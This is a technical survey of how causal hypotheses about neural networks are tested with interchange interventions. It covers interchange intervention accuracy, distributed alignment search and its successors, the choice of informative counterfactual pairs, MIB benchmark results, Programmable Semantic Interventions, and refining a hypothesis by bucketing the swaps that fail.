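# Automatic Generation of Causal Hypotheses for Interchange-Intervention Tests of Neural Networks

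## Background: how a causal hypothesis about a network is tested, and what people write by hand

An interchange intervention is an experiment on a trained neural network. A researcher runs the network on one input, replaces part of its internal activity with the activity that a second input produced, and checks whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. If the predictions hold over many pairs of inputs, this is evidence that the network reaches its answers by something like that algorithm. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to describe the inner workings of neural networks as algorithms that people can read. In the studies that established the method, people wrote the algorithm by hand. More recent work tries to generate it with search procedures, program-extraction methods and language models.

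Every number in a neural network can be inspected, and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) grant in *Causal Abstraction* that weights, vectors and activation functions account for everything a network does. But people cannot draw general principles from an account at that level, so researchers look for a short algorithm that describes the network. An introductory post by the Stanford AI Lab lists the questions people bring to a model, such as whether it is robust to some kind of input, treats groups fairly or is safe to deploy. Such an algorithm helps with those questions only if the network really follows it.

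### Causal models, interventions and alignments

A causal model is a set of variables and rules that compute some of them from others. Input variables depend on no other variable, output variables have none that depend on them, and the rest are intermediate variables. Intervening on a variable means replacing its rule with a fixed value and running the other rules as before. This is like typing a number over a formula in a spreadsheet, which recalculates all the cells that depend on it.

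A neural network fits this definition too. Its variables are its activations, the numbers its units produce while it processes an input, and its rules are its weights and activation functions. So the researcher has two causal models of the same task. One is the network, which is too large for anyone to read, and the other is a small model proposed as a simplification of it, called the high-level hypothesis.

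An alignment between the two is the claim that a given place in the network's activations carries a given high-level variable. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a set of activations for each high-level variable and a function τ that translates the values of those activations into a value of the variable. For inputs and outputs, the translation follows from how people use the network (for instance, an output above zero means "true"). For intermediate variables, somebody has to find the translation and check it by experiment.

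### Adding three numbers

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard example. A network receives three whole numbers x, y and z, each from 0 to 9, and always returns their sum. One hypothesis is that it adds the first two numbers and then the third, as a person might. As a causal model, that hypothesis is S = x + y, output = S + z. The alignment to test is that some location L in the network's hidden layer carries S.

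Suppose the base, the input whose run the researcher alters, is (1, 2, 3), and the source, the input that supplies the replacement activations, is (4, 5, 6). Without a swap, the base gives 6 and the source gives 15. The researcher first does the swap in the causal model, replacing the base's value of S, which is 3, with the source's value, which is 9. The output becomes 9 + 3 = 12, which is the expected answer. The researcher then does the same swap in the network by recording the activations at L during the source run, writing them over the activations at L during the base run, and reading the output.

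This test is stronger than a comparison of inputs with outputs because 12 is not the correct sum of either input. An output of 6 would mean that L made no difference to the answer on this pair, and an output of 15 would mean that L carried everything the answer depends on. A network that adds perfectly could give either result, or a different one. Checking its ordinary outputs would not reveal which, because every correct way of adding three numbers produces the same sums.

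One pair is still weak evidence. Each number in this source exceeds its counterpart in the base by three, so a location that carried y and z would also produce 12. The Stanford AI Lab post uses the same source with the base (1, 3, 5), for which the expected answer of 14 singles out x and y. In the 2021 paper by Geiger and colleagues, the network must agree with the causal model on every pair, which for a thousand possible inputs means a million swaps. If it does, and a matching test succeeds for the location that carries z, the causal model is called a constructive abstraction of the network. Even then, equivalent algorithms, which give the same outputs through different intermediate variables, need to be tested separately.

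A simpler way to look for x + y is to use a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict a variable from activations, but a probe can find a variable that the network doesn't use. The same paper gives an example, a hand-built network in which one hidden unit holds x + y exactly, another holds z exactly, and a third holds the whole sum. The output depends only on the third unit. A probe would find x + y in the first unit with perfect accuracy, even though swapping that unit's value doesn't change the output.

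### Interchange intervention accuracy

Few networks trained on real tasks pass on every pair, so researchers report the share of pairs on which the altered network gives the expected answer. This is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). For a hypothesis with one variable under test, it is

$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{1}{|D|^{2}}\sum_{b\in D}\,\sum_{s\in D}\mathbf{1}\Big[\,\tau\big(N_{L\leftarrow s}(b)\big)=H_{Z\leftarrow s}(b)\,\Big]$$

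D is the set of inputs and |D| is its size. The base b and the source s each range over all of D, which gives |D|² ordered pairs. N is the network and L is the location under test, so N_{L←s}(b) is the network's output on the base when the activations at L are set to their source values. H is the high-level hypothesis and Z is the variable that the alignment places at L, so H_{Z←s}(b) is the expected answer under H when Z is set to its source value. The function τ translates the network's raw output into the terms of the hypothesis, for example from a list of scores into "yes" or "no". The bold 1 equals one when the translated output matches the expected answer and zero otherwise. If a researcher swaps k variables at once, each from its own source, the sum runs over the base and all k sources, and the divisor becomes |D|^{k+1}. With large input sets, people test a sample of the pairs instead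 of all of them.

An IIA of 1 means that every swap had the predicted effect. A lower score has to be compared with a baseline, because a network that answers only yes or no will match many expected answers by chance. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) measured this baseline by swapping arbitrary parts of the activations, and got an IIA of about 0.50 for two hypotheses and about 0.60 for two others. High scores can also mislead, since a flexible enough search can sometimes raise IIA on a network that has learned nothing.

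### From swapping whole activations to distributed alignment search

The simplest swap, called activation patching, replaces a whole activation, such as a language model's full vector at one layer for one token (a word or piece of a word). Papers use the term differently. The 2023 alignment paper uses it as another name for interchange interventions in general, while *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the more elaborate method below as patching in a transformed basis.

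Swapping whole units or vectors fails when a network spreads one variable over several units and uses each unit for several variables. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that computes "p and q". Its two hidden units hold the inputs (1 for true, 0 for false) after a rotation by 20 degrees, and it answers "true" when the units sum to more than 1.8. In the base input, p is false and q is true, while in the source input both are true. Replacing the base's value of p with the source's should change the answer to "true". The base's hidden values are −0.34 and 0.94, and the source's are 0.60 and 1.28. Swapping the first unit gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is below the threshold, so the answer stays "false" and the hypothesis appears wrong. The hypothesis is in fact correct, because rotating the hidden values back by 20 degrees gives p as the first coordinate and q as the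 second, and every swap of these coordinates produces the predicted answer.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that this paper introduced, learns the rotation. It goes as follows.

1. Run the network on the base and on the source, and record the activation vector at a chosen place in each run.
2. Multiply both vectors by an orthogonal matrix R. This rotates the axes and loses no information.
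3. Overwrite a chosen number of coordinates in the rotated base vector with the same coordinates from the rotated source vector. These coordinates span the subspace that is supposed to carry the variable.
4. Multiply the result by the inverse of R, put it back into the base run, and let the network finish.
5. Compare the output with the expected answer and adjust R by gradient descent to reduce the error. The network's weights and the hypothesis stay fixed throughout.

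After R has been trained on many pairs, it picks out the subspace that best functions as the high-level variable. The researcher can then measure IIA on pairs not used in training, as *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) prescribes. Step 5 matters most for automation because the expected answers are the training labels of DAS and come from the hypothesis, so the search cannot start without one.

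In the paper's main experiment, a small network received four objects w, x, y and z and judged whether (w = x) = (y = z), meaning that the two pairs are both equal or both unequal. The team wrote three hypotheses, all of which solve the task perfectly. The first computes both equalities as intermediate values, the second computes only the left equality, and the third stores only the identity of the first object. DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 for the first, up to 0.99 for the second, and at most 0.55 for the third, where chance is 0.50. A brute-force search over groups of units had reached at most 0.60 for the first hypothesis, so the rotation in DAS recovered structure that the search had missed. The team chose the three hypotheses without using DAS, and the first was already the usual account of the task in cognitive science.

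### What later methods automated

To run such a test, an investigator has to supply:

- the variables of the hypothesis
- the rules that connect them
- a distribution of inputs
- pairs of base and source drawn from it
- the expected answer for each pair
- a set of locations in the network to try

Once someone has written the variables and rules as a program, a computer can draw the pairs at random and calculate the expected answers. Most of the work is in writing the program and searching for the location, and the successors of DAS tried to reduce the work of searching.

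DAS leaves the researcher to choose the place in the network and the size of the subspace. For a vector of 1,024 numbers, trying every size would take 1,024 training runs. Boundless DAS, by Wu and colleagues, learns the size during training. It gives each variable a soft boundary that marks how many rotated coordinates belong to it, and sharpens the boundary as training proceeds. Where the method found an alignment, each variable occupied only 5 to 10 per cent of the vector. Wu and colleagues still trained separately at each of seven layers and at each token position of interest.

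*HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) automates the choice of token. It trains a second network that receives a short description of a concept, such as "the country of a city", together with the target model's activations on both inputs, and selects which tokens to pair and which subspace to swap. For the base "Vienna is in" and the source "I love Paris", it pairs the last token of "Vienna" with "Paris", and after the swap the model completes the base sentence with "France". On Llama3-8B, an open language model from Meta, HyperDAS averaged 84.7 out of 100 on RAVEL, a benchmark that checks whether a swap changes one attribute of an entity and leaves its other attributes alone. The previous best method, in which a person had fixed the token in advance, averaged 76.0. HyperDAS needed about 2.4 times as much computation, and its subspace size was set by hand, at 128 of 4,096 dimensions,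 whereas Boundless DAS learns the size.

| What the test needs | DAS | Boundless DAS | HyperDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variables and rules | Person | Person | Person, who names a single concept |
| Input distribution | Person | Person | Benchmark designers |
| Base–source pairs | Random draws | Random draws | Benchmark |
| Expected answers | Output of the hand-written model | Output of the hand-written model | Benchmark labels |
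| Layer | Trial of several | Trial of several | Trial of several |
| Token position | Person | Trial of several | Learning |
| Subspace directions | Learning | Learning | Learning |
| Subspace size | Trial of several | Learning | Trial of several |

Learning happens only in the lower half of the table. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this approach "what-then-where" because the researcher first chooses an algorithm and then looks for its variables in the network. Three rounds of improvement went into the "where" step. With HyperDAS, the researcher specifies even less of the "what" than with its predecessors, only a single variable, such as a city's country, with no algorithm connecting it to others.

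### Two hypotheses written by hand

The 2021 study by Geiger and colleagues had the most elaborate hypothesis of the early work. The network was BERT, a Google language model, further trained on natural-language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences came from a synthetic dataset with many quantifiers and negations. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". BERT classified 88.5 per cent of the test items correctly, compared with 46.3 per cent for an LSTM, an older kind of network.

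The hypothesis was a tree that computes the relation between each word in the first sentence and its counterpart in the second, combines these into relations between phrases, and continues up to the full sentences. It has fourteen intermediate variables between the words and the answer. The researchers tested each variable separately, in a reduced model where it alone mediates between input and output. They tried every variable at 11 layers of BERT, at token positions chosen by hand, which made 154 experiments of a little over an hour each. Every experiment used 1,000 sentence pairs and hence a million swaps.

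Instead of using IIA, they scored the result by finding the largest group of examples within which every swap, in both directions, gave the expected answer. At least one swap in the group had to change the answer. BERT had a substantial group for almost all of the fourteen variables, and the LSTM's groups were much smaller. The relation between the two object phrases, for instance, fitted best in the fourth layer, at the adjective of the first sentence's object. The fit was partial everywhere. A follow-up paper, *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), made a complete fit a goal of training, conjecturing that BERT would solve the task perfectly if it fully represented these relations.

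Some of the researchers had built the dataset two years earlier, and the fourteen-variable tree was the program that assigned its labels. Unlike most tasks, this one therefore came with a complete algorithm before anyone trained BERT on it, and the experiment tested whether BERT had learned the same one.

Wu and colleagues had no such program to borrow when they turned to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters that follows instructions. Their prompt told the model to say yes only if an item cost between two given amounts, and otherwise no. They wrote four algorithms that would answer every such question correctly:

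| Hypothesis | Intermediate variable | Best IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 |
| Left and right boundary | Whether the price is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 |
| Mid-point distance | The mid-point between the limits | 0.70 |
| Bracket identity | The pair of limits as a single value | 0.72 |

Alpaca answered 85 per cent of the questions correctly, which roughly caps a good hypothesis's score. The first two hypotheses reach that level from a baseline of about 0.50, while the other two start from about 0.60 and gain little. The left-boundary alignment also carried over, with no loss of accuracy, to a price bracket not used in the search. This is good evidence that Alpaca checks boundaries, at least compared with computing a mid-point. But the test compared only the four hypotheses that the researchers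 had thought of.

### Why hand-writing is a bottleneck

The Alpaca study acknowledges this: "we are limited by the space of causal models we think to test ourselves". A low score can mean that the network does not follow the hypothesis, or that the search missed the right location. Better searches make the second explanation less likely, but they don't show the researcher what hypothesis to write after one is rejected.

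Hypotheses for the tasks in these studies were also easy to write. Addition, matching pairs, a synthetic logic of quantifiers and a price check all have algorithms that somebody can write in a few lines or had already written. Geiger and colleagues suggested in 2021 that researchers could adapt candidates from linguistics and cognitive science. This works where those fields have modelled the task, but they have not done so for many of the tasks people now give language models. A researcher who wants to know how a model judges whether an argument is sound, for example, has no agreed variables to start from. Without variables there are no expected answers for DAS to use as training targets.

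## Counterfactual pairs that tell rival hypotheses apart

The result of an interchange-intervention test depends on which pairs of inputs are used. Interchange interventions can distinguish algorithms that give the same outputs on ordinary inputs, but only with pairs for which the algorithms would give different answers after the intervention. Such pairs may be a minority.

### Two algorithms for one function

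A logic task from *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with only eight possible inputs. The network receives three values, o1, o2 and o3, each true (1) or false (0), and returns (o1 AND o2) OR o3. The formula (o1 OR o3) AND (o2 OR o3) gives the same output for every input. A network that follows the first formula computes an intermediate variable P = o1 AND o2, while one that follows the second computes Q = o1 OR o3 and combines it with o2 OR o3.

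To test whether a location L carries P or Q, a researcher can use the base (0, 1, 0) and the source (1, 0, 0), for which the network outputs "false" both times. P is 0 in both inputs, so if L carries P, the swap changes nothing and the expected output is still "false". Q is 0 in the base and 1 in the source, so if L carries Q, the swap sets Q to 1. Since o2 is true in the base, the output then becomes "true".

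Most pairs do not. Write b1, b2, b3 for the values in the base and s1, s2, s3 for those in the source. Swapping P gives (s1 AND s2) OR b3, and swapping Q gives (s1 OR s3) AND (b2 OR b3). With eight possible bases and eight possible sources there are 64 ordered pairs, and the two predictions differ on 20 of them:

| Base | Bases of this kind | Swapping P gives | Swapping Q gives | Sources on which they differ | Pairs |
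|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b3 true | 4 | True | s1 OR s3 | 2 | 8 |
| b2 and b3 false | 2 | s1 AND s2 | False | 2 | 4 |
| b2 true, b3 false | 2 | s1 AND s2 | s1 OR s3 | 4 | 8 |

The other 44 pairs cannot distinguish the two hypotheses. If L carries P perfectly, the wrong hypothesis, that L carries Q, still reaches an IIA of 44/64 (0.69) over all 64 pairs, but it scores zero on the 20 informative pairs.

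A location with no influence on the output scores even higher. Swapping P should change the base's answer on only 12 of the 64 pairs, so such a location has an IIA of 0.81 for the hypothesis that L carries P. Much of this score comes from what Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, calls overdetermination. When several causes are each enough to produce an effect, changing one of them has no visible result. Here o3 alone makes the output true, so swapping P cannot change the answer in the half of the pairs where the base has o3 true.

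Li and colleagues trained a network on this task from inputs and outputs alone, and later used the failed swaps to determine that the network follows the first formula.

### Choosing informative pairs

The resulting rule is to test pairs on which the remaining hypotheses disagree, discard every hypothesis the result contradicts, and stop when no available pair separates those that are left. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this rule and cites statistical work from 1967 on experiments that discriminate between models. Every test removes at least one hypothesis, so n hypotheses need at most n − 1 tests. If the true model was on the original list, every hypothesis left at the end agrees with it on all the interventions the researcher allowed. The researcher can check that the procedure has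 finished without knowing which model is true.

Their demonstration used images of three handwritten digits whose ink hue was correlated with their size. Image classifiers trained on 60,000 examples made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when the team edited a single digit, the classifiers' outputs differed from the shape-based labels 26 per cent of the time. With the selection rule, it took an average of 13.6 edits per image to determine what each classifier responded to.

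The guarantee depends on the true model being on the list, which a researcher usually can't know. Khanzadeh and colleagues also tried the procedure on networks that bypass a unit every candidate relies on. It could then finish normally and issue a false guarantee. Twenty further interventions, chosen at random, refuted 69 per cent of the guarantees that covered the unit. Selected pairs are efficient for deciding between the listed hypotheses, but it makes sense to keep some random pairs in the test because they may show that the whole list is wrong.

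Among the pairs on which the hypotheses disagree, a test needs some where P predicts a change of answer and some where Q does. In the example above, P predicts "false", which is already the base's answer, so a location with no influence would look like one that carries P. Of the 20 informative pairs, P predicts a change of answer on 8 and Q on the other 12.

Tao, Chen and Liu (2024), in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, built this requirement into their pairs. They proposed that a language model given a few worked examples in its prompt first infers the answer and then converts it into whatever label words the examples use. Their source prompts used the labels "true" and "false", which their base prompts replaced with "cat" and "dog". They chose a source that the model answered with "true" and a base that it answered with "dog", then copied the activations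 at the last token from the source run into the base run. The expected answer is "cat", the positive answer in the base's vocabulary.

The three words distinguish three outcomes. In Gemma-7B, an open model from Google, swaps in layers 1 to 17 mostly left the output at "dog", so the source's answer had not yet formed there. In layers 18 to 20, the model gave the expected output at least 70 per cent of the time for nearly all the label sets Tao and colleagues tried. In later layers, the output shifted towards "true", which suggests that the model had already turned the answer into a specific word. Tao and colleagues also gave the base and the source different test sentences, because with the same sentence in both, the model could reach the expected answer from the base prompt alone.

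Wu and colleagues' price-bracket study of Alpaca contains a pair that works the same way. The base input has limits of $2.50 and $7.50 and a price of $1.50, and the source input has limits of $3.50 and $8.50 and a price of $9.50. The correct answer to both is "no". If the swapped variable is whether the price exceeds the lower limit, the expected answer after the swap is "yes". If the swapped variable is the whole bracket, the expected answer stays "no", because $1.50 is also outside the source's bracket.

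### Templates and the MIB tasks

The most controlled way to make pairs is to fill in templates. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) uses templates for most of a public benchmark that compares methods for locating causal variables in language models. For each task, the benchmark supplies a causal model written by hand and a fixed set of pairs, and each method has to find the place in the network that carries each variable.

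| Task | What the network does | Variables to locate |
|---|---|---|
| MCQA | Answers a question about an object's colour, with the answer stated in the prompt | Position of the correct option; its letter |
| ARC (Easy) | Answers school science questions with four options | Position of the correct option; its letter |
| Two-digit addition | Completes sums such as "17+25=" | Whether the units digits produce a carry |
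| Indirect object identification | Completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" | Position of the repeated name; which name it is |
| RAVEL | Completes facts about cities | Continent, country and language of the city |

For addition, Mueller and colleagues give the base 17 + 25 and the source 30 + 47. The base has a carry and the source does not, so swapping in the source's carry value should change the network's output from 42 to 32.

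The multiple-choice pairs need more care because the two variables are easy to confuse. Take a base whose options have the labels X, C, P and A, with the correct one in second place, so that the answer is C. The source can differ in the position of the correct option, in the labels, or in both:

| Source | Expected answer if L carries the position | Expected answer if L carries the letter |
|---|---|---|
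| Labels X, C, P, A; fourth correct | A | A |
| Labels K, B, Q, D; second correct | C | B |
| Labels K, B, Q, D; fourth correct | A | D |

In the first row, the variables have the same expected answer. The second row separates them, but a location with no influence would give the same result as one that carries the position. Each hypothesis predicts a different answer only when both features change. Changing several variables at once can therefore be useful, as long as the hypotheses then predict different answers. The common error with templates is to change two variables together so that both have the same expected answer, then credit the result to one of them. Mueller and colleagues warn that simple ways of sampling pairs can under-represent or omit the crucial cases.

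They also drop every example on which the network answers the base or the source incorrectly. This keeps ordinary mistakes out of the score, but the test covers only part of the network's behaviour. Gemma-2 2B, one of the benchmark's four models, answers 65 per cent of the additions correctly, so about a third of its behaviour on that task goes untested.

DAS was the best at locating variables among the methods that Mueller and colleagues compared. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods with non-linear components improved substantially on the earlier results in a competition held on the benchmark later that year. Neither result shows how to find a hypothesis, because the benchmark supplies the causal models that every competitor uses.

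### Random pairs and pairs written by language models

Random pairing takes the least work once the hypothesis exists as a program, but it produces uninformative pairs, as in the logic function example. Adding two final digits produces a carry in 45 of the 100 possible combinations, so about half of all random pairs have the same carry in base and source, and swapping it should have no effect.

Researchers can generate pairs at random and still control the expected answer. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) describes a method for a network that reads a sequence and repeats it. The experimenters draw a target sequence, such as "b d a c", and randomly pick some of its positions, such as the first and third. They make the base by scrambling the items at those positions and the source by scrambling the others. Copying the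 representations of the first and third items from source to base should then make the network output the target sequence, so nobody has to calculate the expected answer.

Calculating expected answers by hand can lead to mistakes. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) illustrates the three-number task with a source of 3, 9 and 7, but gives the sum of the first two numbers as 11 instead of 12. For a base whose third number is 8, it therefore gives an expected answer of 19 instead of 20. A program would not make this mistake, but an error in its rules would mislabel many pairs at once.

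Templates and random draws need inputs with a regular form. For ordinary prose, a language model can make a minimal edit, which changes one property of a text and leaves the rest alone. Agents that run whole investigations also write their own test prompts. Language models play a smaller role in templated sets. Mueller and colleagues used ChatGPT to generate some of the names and objects in theirs, then checked them by hand.

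The nearest measurement of how well this works comes from a related task. In *CasualSynth*, Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026) drew sets of facts from a causal model and had language models turn each set into a document, such as a clinical note. A separate program then extracted the facts from the document and compared them with the original set. If they did not match, the language model received a correction (for example, that it had written "no fever" when the set required a temperature of 39°C) and tried again. With 70-billion-parameter models, more than 96 per cent of the sets eventually produced a document with the right facts.

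That figure is probably too favourable for interchange pairs. It measures success after checking and retries, and the check covered only the listed facts. A minimal edit must also leave unlisted properties unchanged, such as tone, length and the order of facts, any of which might affect the network under test.

The errors that Cheng and colleagues describe are also more likely for unusual combinations of values, because language models tend to override facts that contradict what is usual. If the specification combines a high income with low spending, the text may drift back to high spending. Discarding the failures would therefore remove unusual combinations from the set. This would seriously weaken a test of rival hypotheses, because only unusual combinations can separate variables that normally go together, like ink hue and digit size above. Such inputs can also read unnaturally, however,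 and the network may not handle them as it handles ordinary text.

### Programmable Semantic Interventions

All of these methods still need expected answers, which in most cases come from a hand-written algorithm. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, propose a way to do without the algorithm. They start from the fact that a hypothesis's internal variables and rules affect IIA only through the output they produce. An investigator could therefore declare the expected output directly instead of writing an algorithm to compute it.

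The declaration consists of a list of possible answers and a rule for transferring them from source to base. Everything else comes from measurements on the network. The method (PSI) works as follows on the multiple-choice task, where the variable is the position of the correct option.

For each prompt, the investigator writes an **answer library**, which lists one answer for every value the variable can take. If the prompt asks what colour coconuts are and labels its four options X, C, P and A, the library is those four labels in that order. The investigator can write it without knowing that brown is correct or that brown is the second option.

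**The declared mass and the reading.** The network assigns a probability to each answer in the library. Writing p_i(x) for the probability of the i-th answer to prompt x, and k for the number of answers, Muratore and Mathis define

$$Z(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_i(x),\qquad q_i(x)=\frac{p_i(x)}{Z(x)}$$

Z is the declared mass, the share of the network's probability that falls on the library. The list q is the reading, which gives each answer's fraction of that share. In their example, the network gives C a probability of 0.70 and each of the other three labels 0.05. The declared mass is therefore 0.85, with the remaining 0.15 on answers outside the library, and the reading is (0.06, 0.82, 0.06, 0.06). A low declared mass would suggest that the investigator had listed the wrong answers.

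The **transfer rule** turns the readings of the source and base into a target τ, the reading that the base should have after the swap. For the position variable, the rule is a full swap, τ = q(s), where s is the source. If the source has labels K, B, Q and D and the network favours the fourth, the target puts most of its weight on the fourth place, which is labelled A in the base. The rule works across prompts with different labels because both libraries list the answers by position.

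Other tasks need a rule that switches between the source and base values. In RAVEL, for instance, swapping a city's continent should not affect the answer to a question about its language. For a base b, the rule is τ = γq(s) + (1 − γ)q(b), where γ is 1 if the base prompt asks about the swapped attribute and 0 otherwise.

**The loss.** The method learns and swaps a subspace as DAS does. It draws the pairs at random, giving each prompt a different prompt as its source. After the swap it measures the base's new probabilities and compares them with the target. Cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far predicted probabilities are from a target, splits into three terms:

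$$-\sum_{i}\tau_i\log p_i \;=\; H(\tau)+\mathrm{KL}(\tau\,\|\,q)-\log Z$$

Here p, q and Z are the values after the swap. H(τ) is the entropy of the target, which the subspace cannot affect. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the new reading equals the target and grows as the two differ more. The last term penalises probability on answers outside the library.

Suppose the network is as confident of the fourth option in the source as it was of the second in the base. If the swap has no effect, the divergence is about 2.0 and the last term about 0.16. Swapping a subspace that carries the position brings the divergence close to zero. Muratore and Mathis drop the last term in most experiments but keep it for addition, where answers run to several tokens and the network can more easily give an answer outside the list.

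### Results on MIB

PSI received neither the hand-written causal models nor the curated pairs for the tasks below. The scores are IIA in per cent, averaged over layers, with the best layer's score in brackets. The DAS scores are the benchmark's published results.

| Variable | Gemma-2 2B, DAS | Gemma-2 2B, PSI | Llama-3.1 8B, DAS | Llama-3.1 8B, PSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position (MCQA) | 77 (93) | 76 (92) | 77 (91) | 80 (91) |
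| Position (ARC) | 76 (88) | 71 (89) | 74 (84) | 80 (92) |
| Carry (addition) | 31 (35) | 38 (46) | 54 (65) | 52 (64) |
| Continent (RAVEL) | 75 (85) | 68 (80) | 75 (83) | 64 (77) |

A random subspace of the same size averages 33 on the positions, 26 on the carry and about 62 on the continent. PSI scores close to DAS on the first three tasks but below it on all three RAVEL attributes in both models. For the continent of a city, the network's top-ranked answer in the library was correct on only 43.8 per cent of prompts, so the targets were poor from the start.

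PSI also had more training data and more updates than the published DAS runs. When Muratore and Mathis retrained both methods with the same number of updates and examples, at one layer of Gemma-2 2B, PSI scored 90.2 on the MCQA position and DAS 91.7. They also split these scores by type of pair. Both methods scored 100 on pairs where only the position of the correct option differs, but those pairs cannot distinguish the position from the letter. On pairs where position and letters both differ, which test the claim most strictly, PSI scored 79.3 and DAS 85.6. This gap is weak evidence because it amounts to two or three of only 37 pairs.

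Another experiment measured how much curated pairs contribute to training. Shuffling which source went with which base, while keeping the same prompts, lowered the score by 0.07 points when the targets came from the network and by 1.34 points when they came from the algorithm. Restricting the sources to a smaller set of prompts lowered it by 5.6 points. Varied sources therefore matter more than careful matching for learning where a known variable is located. This does not make informative pairs less important for choosing between hypotheses, because all of these runs searched for the same declared variable and were still scored on the benchmark's curated pairs.

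### Questions without an answer key

The science questions in ARC are a better test of the method's purpose, because no short algorithm answers them. Muratore and Mathis trained on 2,241 questions, of which Gemma-2 2B answers 79.7 per cent correctly, without removing the ones it gets wrong. They then swapped the learned subspace between 589 pairs of new questions and checked whether the base took on the source's answer, right or wrong. They compared three kinds of training target:

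| Training target | Base gives the source's answer, all pairs | Same, where the network answers the source wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| The network's full reading (PSI) | 94.8% | 85.9% |
| The network's top answer only | 92.9% | 79.3% |
| The correct answer | 92.4% | 72.1% |
| No swap | 25.6% | 30.6% |

The differences are small over all pairs but larger for the 111 pairs in the last column, where a subspace trained on correct answers does worst. This makes sense, because an interchange intervention is meant to reveal what the network computes, and on these questions the network does not compute the correct answer. A fourth target kept the network's top answer and its confidence in that answer, but spread the remaining probability evenly over the other answers. It reached 84.7 per cent in that column, so most of the gain comes from recording how confident the network was.

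The order reverses on the benchmark's own score, where the subspace trained on correct answers gets 71.5 and PSI gets 70.0. That score excludes questions the network gets wrong and gives credit for the correct answer, so it cannot measure PSI's advantage.

### Requested answers

The library fixes the meaning of each position in a reading, so an investigator can also request a reading directly, without a source prompt. Muratore and Mathis trained the subspace together with a small linear controller that converts the difference between the requested and current readings into an edit inside the subspace. Half of the training requests were readings that other prompts produce, and the other half were arbitrary distributions over the library.

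The controller succeeded in 94.8 per cent of requests for a particular option on new multiple-choice prompts. (The science questions have the same figure by coincidence.) The same kind of controller succeeded in 81.7 per cent of requests when attached to a subspace from DAS, and 34.2 per cent in a random subspace. For the carry in addition, PSI reached 63.7 per cent, where chance is 50. The controller can also produce readings that no real prompt gives, such as an even split between two options. Training for control reduced interchange accuracy on the multiple-choice task by 1.9 points. The results show that the subspace can control the answer, but they add no evidence about the steps by which the network normally reaches it.

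### What the investigator still declares

PSI removes the algorithm, the correct answers and the matched pairs from the list of things a person has to supply. The person still chooses:

- the task, the prompts and which prompts are similar enough to swap
- the variable and the library of answers that correspond to its values
- the transfer rule, and for RAVEL also the question that measures the source's value
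- the layers and token positions to try, and the size of the subspace

The library is easy to write for a question with four labelled options. For the carry, it contains the sum with and without the carry, such as 75 and 65 for 47 + 28, so the investigator has to solve the task and know what a carry does. For indirect object identification, Muratore and Mathis still took the targets from the benchmark's causal model because of how the benchmark scores that task. They expect libraries for more abstract variables to be hard to write. They also note that more than one subspace may support the same declared transfer, so a high score does not uniquely identify the variable.

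More is lost on a task like the logic function at the start of this section. Its library would be "true" and "false", and under a full swap the base should take on the source's output, which describes neither P nor Q. With (0, 0, 1) as the base and (0, 0, 0) as the source, a full swap predicts "false", while swapping P predicts "true" because o3 is true in the base. A rule for P would need the value of o1 AND o2 in the source, and the network's output doesn't reveal it, since "true" may be due to o3 alone. The investigator would have to write a formula for P, which means writing the disputed part of the algorithm.

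PSI therefore suits variables whose values correspond one-to-one with answers, such as the position of the chosen option. On the four-option science questions, it can find where the network represents the chosen option, but it has no variables for the steps that led to that choice.

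## Refining a hypothesis from the swaps that fail

An intermediate IIA is hard to interpret. If the network gives the expected answer on 70 per cent of swaps, the hypothesis may be right about most inputs, or it may be wrong and agree with the network for some other reason. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger raise this problem in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, as do Li and colleagues in their work on the logic function. Both teams examine the individual pairs for what the failed swaps have in common, which can reveal a variable that the hypothesis lacks.

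Take the function (o1 AND o2) OR o3 again, with P standing for o1 AND o2. A researcher who doesn't know how the network computes this function can start by hypothesizing only that some location L carries the final answer. If so, swapping the source's value at L into the base run should always make the network return the source's answer. Suppose L carries only o3. With the base (1, 1, 0) and the source (0, 0, 0), the expected answer is "false", but the network still has the base's value of P, which is true, so it returns "true".

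Over all 64 pairs, 52 swaps give the expected answer, for an IIA of 0.81. The other 12 follow a pattern:

| Base | Source | Pairs | Failed swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| P false | P false | 36 | 0 |
| P true | P true | 4 | 0 |
| P false | P true | 12 | 6 |
| P true | P false | 12 | 6 |

Every failed swap pairs an input where P is true with one where P is false. Sorting the inputs by which swaps succeed would give two groups that differ in P, the variable the hypothesis left out.

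### The bucketing method

Li and colleagues turned this into a procedure that they call bucketing.

1. Choose a task and drop every input that the network answers wrongly, as the MIB benchmark does.
2. Find an alignment for one variable, with DAS or by swapping whole vectors. If IIA is close to 1, there may be nothing to repair, and if it is at chance, the alignment is probably worthless. The method is for scores in between.
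3. Swap every input with every other in both directions, and link two inputs if both swaps give the expected answer. Then search for large groups in which nearly all the inputs have links to one another.
4. Train a classifier to predict which group an input belongs to, and try it on inputs that played no part in the grouping.

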